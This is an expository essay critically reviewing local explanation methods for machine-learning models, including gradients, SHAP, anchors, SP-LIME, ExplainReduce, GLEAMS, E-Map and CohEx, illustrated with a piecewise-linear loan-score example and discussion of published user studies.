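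An explanation can be correct and non-trivial without being informative. A decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is 0 at almost every input. Learning that the gradient at x0 is 0 therefore rules out only the trees with a split exactly at x0. The remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set could. This is true even of trees with a depth of three, so explanations of a simple model can be uninformative if the method doesn't suit the model.

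### A slope at one point

If we knew that the loan score was linear, a score of 0.6 and slopes of (2, 0) at (0.8, 0.6) would leave only one possible formula, 2x1 − 1. If we knew only that the score was a differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, knowing the slopes wouldn't reduce the complexity. Suppose a function gives 0.6 at (0.8, 0.6) and fits random labels at n other points as well as possible. None of these points will be at exactly (0.8, 0.6), so we can draw a circle around the applicant small enough to exclude them all. Inside the circle, we can bend the function until its slopes at her point are (2, 0). Its values at the n points don't change, so it still fits the labels equally well.

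It wouldn't help to know that the score was nearly linear. The function

2x1 − 1 − 0.001 sin(3000(x1 − 0.8))

never differs from 2x1 − 1 by more than 0.001, but its slope for x1 at the applicant's point is −1.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if there is a limit on both the steepness of the slopes and the curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. A limit on steepness alone isn't enough. If the slopes change by at most β per unit of distance, the linear formula based on the gradient is wrong by at most βh²/2 at a distance h from the instance. At a distance of 0.1, this is 0.005 for β = 1 but 0.5 for β = 100. The gradient counts as informative in both cases, even though the second limit is almost no help with a score between 0 and 1. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation provides.

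The provider can also include the limit in the explanation, by guaranteeing that the slopes change by no more than a stated rate within a stated radius. The provider would then be promising stability, which researchers usually measure afterwards. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.6), the bank could guarantee that the slopes are (2, 0) and stay constant within a radius of 0.14. Together with her score, this guarantee would determine the score of everyone in that circle.

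### SHAP and anchors on deep trees

The result for gradients isn't very surprising, since a gradient depends only on the model's behaviour extremely close to the instance. SHAP has a similar problem, even though it averages outputs over the whole population.

With the whole population as the background, the applicant's attributions of 0.323 and −0.057 depend on only four numbers: her score, the average score with x1 fixed at 0.8, the average score with x2 fixed at 0.6, and the average score of all applicants. The points where x1 is exactly 0.8 or x2 is exactly 0.6 form two lines with no area in the unit square. Another lender could give the same scores on these lines, score everyone else differently, and still produce the same attributions for her, as long as the overall average stayed at 1/3.

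Decision trees of unlimited depth can do this and still fit random labels at any n points, so SHAP isn't informative about them. It also isn't informative about models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though it recovers each feature's contribution to them exactly, relative to that contribution's average.

SHAP does become informative if the trees have a maximum depth K, because a tree then has at most 2^K endpoints. A tree that uses all of them to fit random labels may be unable to also produce the average output that the attributions imply. But the proof relies on samples of at least 2^K inputs, which is more than a million for a depth of 20, so for large trees SHAP may give very little information even where it is technically informative.

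Whether an anchor is informative about deep trees depends on whether its precision is exactly 1. If the precision is lower, the anchor is uninformative, because a deep tree can give the opposite prediction at any n points in the box by placing each in a tiny region of its own, while keeping the overall precision at the stated value. If the precision is 1, no such exceptions are possible, and the anchor is informative about trees of any depth. The exact rules in the section on boxes give this guarantee.

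Counterfactual explanations, which give an input that would receive a different decision, also need a guarantee. If the refused applicant at (0.4, 0.5) learns only that someone at (0.75, 0.5) would be approved, she knows one more decision, which isn't informative when the model could be any of a large set of functions. If the bank also guarantees that this is the nearest approved point, she knows that it refuses everyone less than 0.35 away from her. In practice, software searches for a nearby point without proving that it is the nearest, so it can't guarantee this.

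Exact rules and guaranteed counterfactuals are informative even about very complex functions. The title of Günther and colleagues' paper therefore overstates their theorems by restricting informative explanations to simple functions.

### What the worst case leaves open

If a rule has a precision of 0.95, a randomly chosen applicant who satisfies it has a 95% chance of getting the same decision, which is useful. So it seems odd that, when informativeness is measured with Rademacher complexity, an anchor with a precision of 0.999 can be uninformative while one with a precision of 1 is informative. This happens because the inputs are drawn first and the function that fits them best is chosen afterwards, so all the exceptions can fall on those inputs. A bank, by contrast, normally fixes its model before anyone picks the applicants who will test an explanation.

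The applicant can also subtract the sum of her SHAP attributions from her score to get the average score of all applicants, 1/3, a fact that this measure ignores. Günther and colleagues say that recipients can't deduce any tangible information from current local explanations unless the provider adds a guarantee. That claim is too strong for anchors and SHAP, but it is fair for gradients, because a slope at one point implies nothing about any other point, even for a fixed model, unless something limits the curvature.

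Defenders of local explanations can also reply that a trained model isn't an arbitrary function. Li and colleagues found that formulas fitted around nearby inputs could predict the outputs of neural networks with low error on several standard datasets. Günther and colleagues themselves cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature. These are good reasons to doubt that the worst case is typical. But anyone who relies on this reply has to supply evidence with the explanation that the particular model is smooth enough, which is close to what the researchers recommend.

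A local explanation can mislead even when the model is well behaved, if the method doesn't measure local importance. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) argues that LIME and local Shapley values can't reliably detect locally important features, even with exact calculations and independent features. The loan example meets both conditions, and SHAP still gave x2 an attribution of −0.057 at a point where small changes in x2 have no effect.

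Günther and colleagues argue that local explanations necessarily imply something about other inputs, because all the practical methods examine the model at those inputs. They are replying to another possible objection, that a local explanation should give the reason for one decision, not reveal the function behind it. Their reply seems right, since the statement that x2 made no difference to an applicant's score is a claim about the score she would have received with a different x2.

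Some people want to use explanations to learn about the world rather than the model. Oh (2026) argues in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation aren't enough, because neither shows that the model works the way the phenomenon does. For example, a model might predict a disease accurately from the hospital a patient attends. A faithful explanation would name the hospital, but it wouldn't show that the hospital causes the disease. Oh accepts that such explanations can suggest hypotheses to test with other evidence.

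Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanation methods are unlikely to be appropriate under the EU's AI Act, including Article 86, unless providers add further information. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022) had already combined legal, philosophical and technical arguments against relying on such methods to meet legal duties to explain. The theorems are a good reason to demand a stated region and a guarantee, but they can't settle what the Act requires, which is a question of legal interpretation.

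All these results concern one explanation at a time. Günther and colleagues say that if each explanation is uninformative by itself, any number of them together will be too. This is true of gradients of arbitrary differentiable functions, because we can bend a function around many separate points as easily as around one. But the claim doesn't follow from the definition of "uninformative" alone. One explanation could rule out half of the complicated functions, and a second could rule out the rest. Neither would lower the complexity by itself, but together they would leave only simple functions.

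## Combining local explanations into a description of the whole model

Four local explanations, one for each triangle of the unit square, describe the loan score completely. For most models, nobody knows in advance how many different explanations there are, and a method that explains 10,000 instances one at a time returns 10,000 formulas. To describe the model, someone has to select, merge or group these formulas and then state which inputs each one applies to.

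### Picking explanations that show the important features

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, chooses a few explanations for a person to read. It starts from the LIME explanations of n instances and a budget B, the number of explanations the person has time for. The sizes of the weights go into a table W with one row per instance and one column per feature. The importance of feature j is

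I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|)

and the coverage of a set V of explanations is

c(V) = Σ_j I_j, summed over the features j that have a non-zero weight in at least one explanation in V

This coverage adds up the importance of features. It doesn't measure the share of inputs to which the explanations apply.

Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so SP-LIME builds a set one explanation at a time, each time adding the one that increases coverage the most. Suppose there are five explanations of film reviews, and every non-zero weight in them is 1. The word "plot" appears in four of the explanations, so its importance is √4 = 2. Every other word appears in only one, so its importance is 1.

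| Explanation | Words | Coverage alone | Gain after picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plot, dull, slow | 4 | – |
| 2 | plot, superb | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | plot | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | plot | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | cast, music | 2 | 2 |

With a budget of two, SP-LIME picks the first explanation and then the fifth, because the second mostly repeats "plot". The two selected explanations have a combined coverage of 6 out of a possible 7.

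This greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same budget B. An explanation never adds more coverage to a set than to a subset of it. At each step, adding all B explanations from the best set would close the remaining gap to the best coverage, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of that gap on its own. The greedy choice does at least as well. After B steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original, which is 33% for B = 5 and always less than 1/e.

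The guarantee is about which features the reader sees, not how well the explanations describe the model. If we take one applicant from each triangle of the loan square and use the exact slopes as weights, x1 has importance 2 and x2 has importance 1.41. The explanation from the top triangle, (1, 1), contains both features, so it has full coverage by itself and adding another explanation would not improve SP-LIME's score. A reader who saw only that explanation would not learn that x2 lowers the score in the bottom triangle and has no effect in the right one.

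SP-LIME is better suited to finding features that a model shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with simulated users, adding ten artificial features that were related to the correct class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the better forest more often than randomly picked LIME explanations did, especially when the user saw only a few explanations.

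### Keeping the explanations that predict best

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects explanations by how well they predict the model's outputs. The method starts from a large set of local explanations, each of which must give a prediction for any input, as a linear formula can. It applies every explanation to every item in a dataset and records the error. An explanation counts as faithful for an item if its error on that item is at most ε.

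ExplainReduce then picks k explanations, called proxies. It can maximise the share of items for which at least one proxy is faithful, minimise the average error when each item uses its best proxy, or balance the two. It picks greedily, like SP-LIME, and has a similar guarantee. For the average error, it is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible reduction. It outputs the proxies and a list that matches each item to the proxy with the lowest error for that item.

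ExplainReduce would recover the four triangles from exact local formulas of the loan score. Each formula is exact for 25% of applicants and within 0.1 of the score for 35%, so all four are needed to be exact for everyone. Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on artificial data with four clusters, each with its own linear formula, and the four proxies closely matched the true formulas. They also took 500 explanations of a random forest that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that form after protons collide, and reduced them to four formulas. These formulas agreed with the physics. For example, wider jets were more likely to come from a gluon than from a quark.

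However, matching an item to its best proxy requires the model's output for that item, and choosing among several formulas after seeing that output makes it easy to get a low error. For example, if the five "explanations" are the constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, one of them is within 0.1 of each applicant's score, although none uses a feature.

For a new item, the researchers use the proxy of the nearest training item. This makes the test fairer, but if the data are dense, an applicant's nearest neighbour has nearly the same score, so even the five constants would predict new scores well. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from the matching, so a low error has to be interpreted together with the formulas.

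### Fitting a formula in every box

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) divides the whole input space into boxes and fits a linear formula in each, so every formula comes with its own region and a reader doesn't need a list of matched items. It requires only a black-box model and the range of every feature, and it assumes that all features are continuous. It places points throughout the space with a Sobol sequence, which spreads them more evenly than random sampling, and queries the model at each one.

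GLEAMS fits one linear formula to all the points, then splits the space into two boxes and repeats the procedure in each. It stops splitting a box when the box's formula has an R² above 0.95 or the box has too few points. To choose a split, it sorts the points in a box along one feature and adds up the formula's errors in that order, each multiplied by the point's inputs. The errors roughly cancel if the formula fits everywhere, but the running total drifts away from zero if the model bends. GLEAMS splits on the feature with the largest drift, at the point where the total is furthest from zero.

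The result is a tree of boxes. Explaining a new input takes a few comparisons and no further queries to the model, and the size of the box shows how far its formula reaches. For a global summary, GLEAMS averages the size of each feature's slope over all boxes, weighted by volume. Over the four triangles of the loan score, this average is 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. The best single linear formula gives x2 a slope of 0, so the average is a better summary.

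GLEAMS recovered two artificial models exactly, but both were piecewise linear on boxes. The loan score bends along diagonals, and boxes can only approximate a diagonal with steps. The table shows the error if we start with the whole square, cut it into four smaller squares, and then cut every square that a diagonal still crosses.

| Boxes | Error of the linear formulas (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
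| 4 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.021 |
| 40 | 0.007 |

Sixteen boxes are accurate enough for most purposes, but the score has only four pieces. GLEAMS's stopping rule would produce even more boxes. When a diagonal crosses a square box from corner to corner, the best linear formula for that box has an R² of 0.94 if the box is on the right side of the loan square and 0.75 if it is on the left. These values don't change as the box shrinks, because the variation in the score shrinks along with the error. If every cut produced boxes like these, GLEAMS would keep cutting until it ran out of points, long after the errors had become negligible.

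Visani and colleagues tested how well GLEAMS ranks features on real data. For each input, they compared the sizes of the attributions with how much the model's output changes when each feature varies within the input's box. For a neural network trained on wine data, the rank correlation was 0.77, against 0.51 for LIME and 0.53 for SHAP. For one trained on house sales, it was −0.19, against 0.63 for LIME and 0.82 for SHAP. They blame the low correlation on the larger number of features in the house sales data and expect more points to help. The paper gives the number of points as 15, which would be too few for a single split on the wine data, so the intended number is probably 2^15, or 32,768.

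### Grouping inputs that share an explanation

Many of the boxes around a diagonal have the same formula as other boxes, so merging them would shorten the description. *Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) does this for binary classifiers. The algorithm, E-Map, starts with one box that spans the range of interest. It explains the model at each corner with a linear formula fitted around the nearest point of the decision boundary, much as Laugel and colleagues did. If these explanations differ by more than a tolerance ε, E-Map splits the box along the feature for which the explanations differ most between opposite sides of the box.

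When no box needs another split, E-Map merges boxes whose explanations are similar enough. Each merged group gets the average of its boxes' explanations, weighted by volume. The lender's decision boundary has three straight parts, so an ideal map would have three groups, one for the applicants nearest to each part. E-Map checks only the corners of each box, so it can miss a change in the middle. The number of corners also doubles with each added feature, so with 20 features the first box has over a million.

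One published map describes a model that predicts heart disease from age, cholesterol and an ECG reading. The map has eight boxes, arranged in four groups. For patients aged 29 to 44 with cholesterol between 285 and 364, cholesterol has a weight of 0.68 and age 0.26. For those aged 63 to 77 with cholesterol below 284 and an ECG reading of 0 or 1, age has the largest weight, 0.45. A doctor can use such a description, but the printed version leaves out some patients, such as a 50-year-old with a cholesterol of 400.

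*Cohort explanations* group instances instead of boxes. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a dataset, a model, a local attribution method and the number of groups the user expects. It picks random instances as centres and assigns every other instance to the nearest one. It then recomputes each instance's attributions using only the members of its group as background data, averages them within each group, and adds or removes centres to make the attributions in each group more alike. It repeats these steps until the groups stop improving, and reports the best result from several random starts.

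Recomputing the attributions removes some influence from outside the group. For example, SHAP gave x2 an attribution of −0.057 at (0.8, 0.6) because it compared the loan applicant with the whole population. If the background is instead a group spread evenly over x1 from 0.6 to 0.9 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6, the score is 2x1 − 1 throughout the group, so SHAP correctly gives x2 an attribution of 0.

However, the attribution of x1 falls from 0.323 to 0.1 because she now differs less from the people she is compared with. Over the whole group, the signed attributions of x1 average to 0, although the slope of x1 is 2 everywhere. A group average of SHAP values is therefore useful only if it averages their absolute values.

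The smaller attributions also affect CohEx's results. Meng and colleagues defined loss as the squared distance between each member's attributions and the group average. On bicycle-hire data, with SHAP as the local method, CohEx had a loss of 0.32, compared with 0.48 for a version that did not recompute the attributions and 0.66 for VINE, an earlier method. Smaller attributions are automatically closer together, so part of this gain may only be a change of scale.

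CohEx's groups also vary between runs, so someone who ran it twice could get two quite different descriptions of the same model. The researchers measured how well the groups from repeated runs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. CohEx scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on their three tasks. REPID, which forms groups with a decision tree, scored 1 on two tasks and 0.47 on the third.

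GLocalX merges local rules rather than formulas or attributions. According to Visani and colleagues' summary, it combines the rules hierarchically until they form a global explanation. In the loan example, one rule approves applicants with an x1 of at least 0.75, and another approves those with an x1 of at least 0.6 and an x2 of at least 0.9. Both rules are always right, but together they cover only 26.5% of applicants. A merged rule, "x1 at least 0.6", covers 40% of applicants but is right for only 76% of those it covers. Anyone merging rules has to decide how much precision to give up for a shorter list.

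### How many pieces are enough

The tests of these methods used similar numbers of pieces but measured different things.

| Method | Pieces | Accuracy as a substitute for the model | How a new input finds its piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME | 4 explanations | 49% and 56% of predictions right | nearest chosen instance |
| E-Map | 4 groups | 86% and 88% of predictions right | ranges of the boxes |
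| ExplainReduce | 5 of 500 explanations | error close to that of all 500 on most of 12 datasets | nearest training item |
| GLocalX | a few rules | close to the full set of local rules on census data | conditions of the rules |
| GLEAMS | not reported for real data | not reported for real data | ranges of the boxes |
| CohEx | 4 groups | not measured | nearest centre |

Chowdhury and colleagues compared SP-LIME and E-Map on two medical datasets, with four types of classifier. SP-LIME did about as well as guessing between two classes. The test put SP-LIME at a disadvantage because it used each chosen explanation to predict the class of every nearby point, which SP-LIME was never meant to do. But a reader given four explanations, without the regions where they apply, would have to use them in much the same way.

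E-Map needs a longer description than SP-LIME to achieve its accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues score readability as 1 divided by the number of values a reader has to look at. SP-LIME scored 0.083 (12 values) and E-Map scored 0.017 (about 60). These scores are consistent with explanations that use three features, although Chowdhury and colleagues say the comparison used all the features. Each box needs two limits per feature, so with 20 features a map of eight boxes would need 320 limits as well as the weights.

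Accuracy also depends on the model. With the tolerance ε fixed at 0.6, E-Map reproduced 97% and 99% of the predictions of a logistic regression, but only 56% and 69% of those of a support vector machine with a curved boundary. The tolerance limits how much the explanations at the corners of a box may differ, but this limit evidently doesn't guarantee that their average predicts the model's decisions.

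ExplainReduce reports the most encouraging result for short descriptions. Adding proxies beyond the fifth changed the error little, and the procedure needed only about 500 local explanations to choose from, even for datasets with over 100,000 items. But a few proxies can match the full set of local explanations without matching the model. On census data, one linear formula for everyone had a lower error on new items than the full set of 500 local formulas, although it was accurate to within ε for only about 60% of the items. Five formulas are easy to read, but a user also has to know which one applies to a given item, and a list of nearest neighbours isn't a readable way to show that.

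The comparison with GLocalX is harder to interpret. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that ExplainReduce matched or beat GLocalX on all but one classification dataset, and took seconds where GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds. They warn that the local rules were weak predictors, so very few rules were enough to match them. They also say they settled conflicts between rules by using the rule with the highest accuracy on the test set. If they did exactly this, the results for both methods are too favourable.

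In *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues give the clearest figures on how accuracy grows with the number of pieces. Their method, GROUX, clusters the data and trains a logistic regression on the correct labels in each cluster, rather than explaining an existing model. Within their own clusters, the regressions had an AUC of 0.784 with an average of 3.4 clusters and 0.891 with 57.8. That gain of about 0.11 required about 58 formulas, more than anyone could comfortably read.

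Most of that gain disappears when new cases have to be assigned to clusters. With settings tuned for each dataset, GROUX's formulas had an average AUC of 0.837 within their clusters. When GROUX predicted new cases by assigning each one to the cluster with the nearest centre, its AUC was 0.729 at best. An ordinary decision tree reached 0.717, with 134 nodes on average compared with GROUX's 16 formulas. Good local formulas are therefore not enough for a good global description, because errors in assigning inputs to formulas can cancel the accuracy gained by using more formulas.

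### What people conclude from a few explanations

A short, accurate description can still mislead its readers. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) distinguish tests of whether an explanation reflects the model from tests of whether it is useful to people, and recommend both. They point out that explanations that are easier to understand may reflect the model less well.

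Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people in 2016. The first two again used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, in which a classifier could identify the class from irrelevant words such as "Posting". To measure how well a classifier would do on text from outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

In the first experiment, people chose between two classifiers. One was the classifier from the section on LIME, which was right for 94% of the held-back posts but only 57.3% of the web pages. The other was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, and it was right for 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the web pages. Anyone who judged by accuracy on the posts would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The participants were recruited online and knew something about religion but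 weren't experts in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with six words in each explanation. A hundred people took part in each version of the experiment.

Most people chose the better classifier in every version. They did so more often with LIME than with the method that removes the most influential words one by one, and more often when SP-LIME picked the posts than when they were picked at random. Even the weaker explanations usually led to the right choice, so the task may have been easy. A person only had to notice which list contained more words about religion. No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added to reading the posts.

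In the second experiment, people tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words it shouldn't use. Ten people each saw ten explanations, each containing ten words. The researchers removed each person's marked words and retrained the classifier, which produced ten new versions. Five new people worked on each of these, and another five on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

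Accuracy on the web pages rose, and more so with SP-LIME than with randomly picked posts. People removed 200 words on average with SP-LIME and 157 with random picking. They saw at most 300 words over the three rounds, so they deleted at least two thirds of the words SP-LIME showed them. This experiment gives stronger evidence than the first because it measured an improvement on data the participants had never seen. People can use local explanations to find faults that affect the whole model, at least when the faults are words that obviously don't belong.

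For the third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to recognise snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

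| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had not mentioned snow did so afterwards, which is a large effect even for a small group. But there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again may have prompted some students to look harder. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one or just make them more suspicious.

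All three experiments tested whether people notice a feature that the model shouldn't use. Predicting what the model will do with a new input is harder, because the reader has to judge how far each explanation reaches. For example, the exact slope for x2 is 0 for the loan applicants at both (0.8, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5). Someone who saw these two explanations could reasonably conclude that x2 never matters, but it matters for half of all applicants. Rules at least specify which inputs they cover, and the small 2018 user study of Anchors favoured them over LIME's weights.

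Chowdhury and colleagues directly tested how well people could predict a classifier's decisions, using ten students who had taken a machine-learning course. They compared their maps with MUSE, which describes a model with two levels of if-then rules, one that picks out a group and one that gives the decision for it. The students predicted the classifier's decisions 8.5% more accurately with MUSE, but with so few participants this difference could easily be chance. With the maps, they were 46% more accurate at naming the main features in a part of the input space.

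The feature-naming test gave the maps an advantage because the researchers took the correct answers from LIME, whose explanations E-Map is designed to approximate. Seven of the ten students found the maps more informative, but only three found them easier to understand. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the maps are "unarguably" preferable for learning which features matter in a region. Ten students and an answer key taken from LIME are too little evidence for that conclusion.
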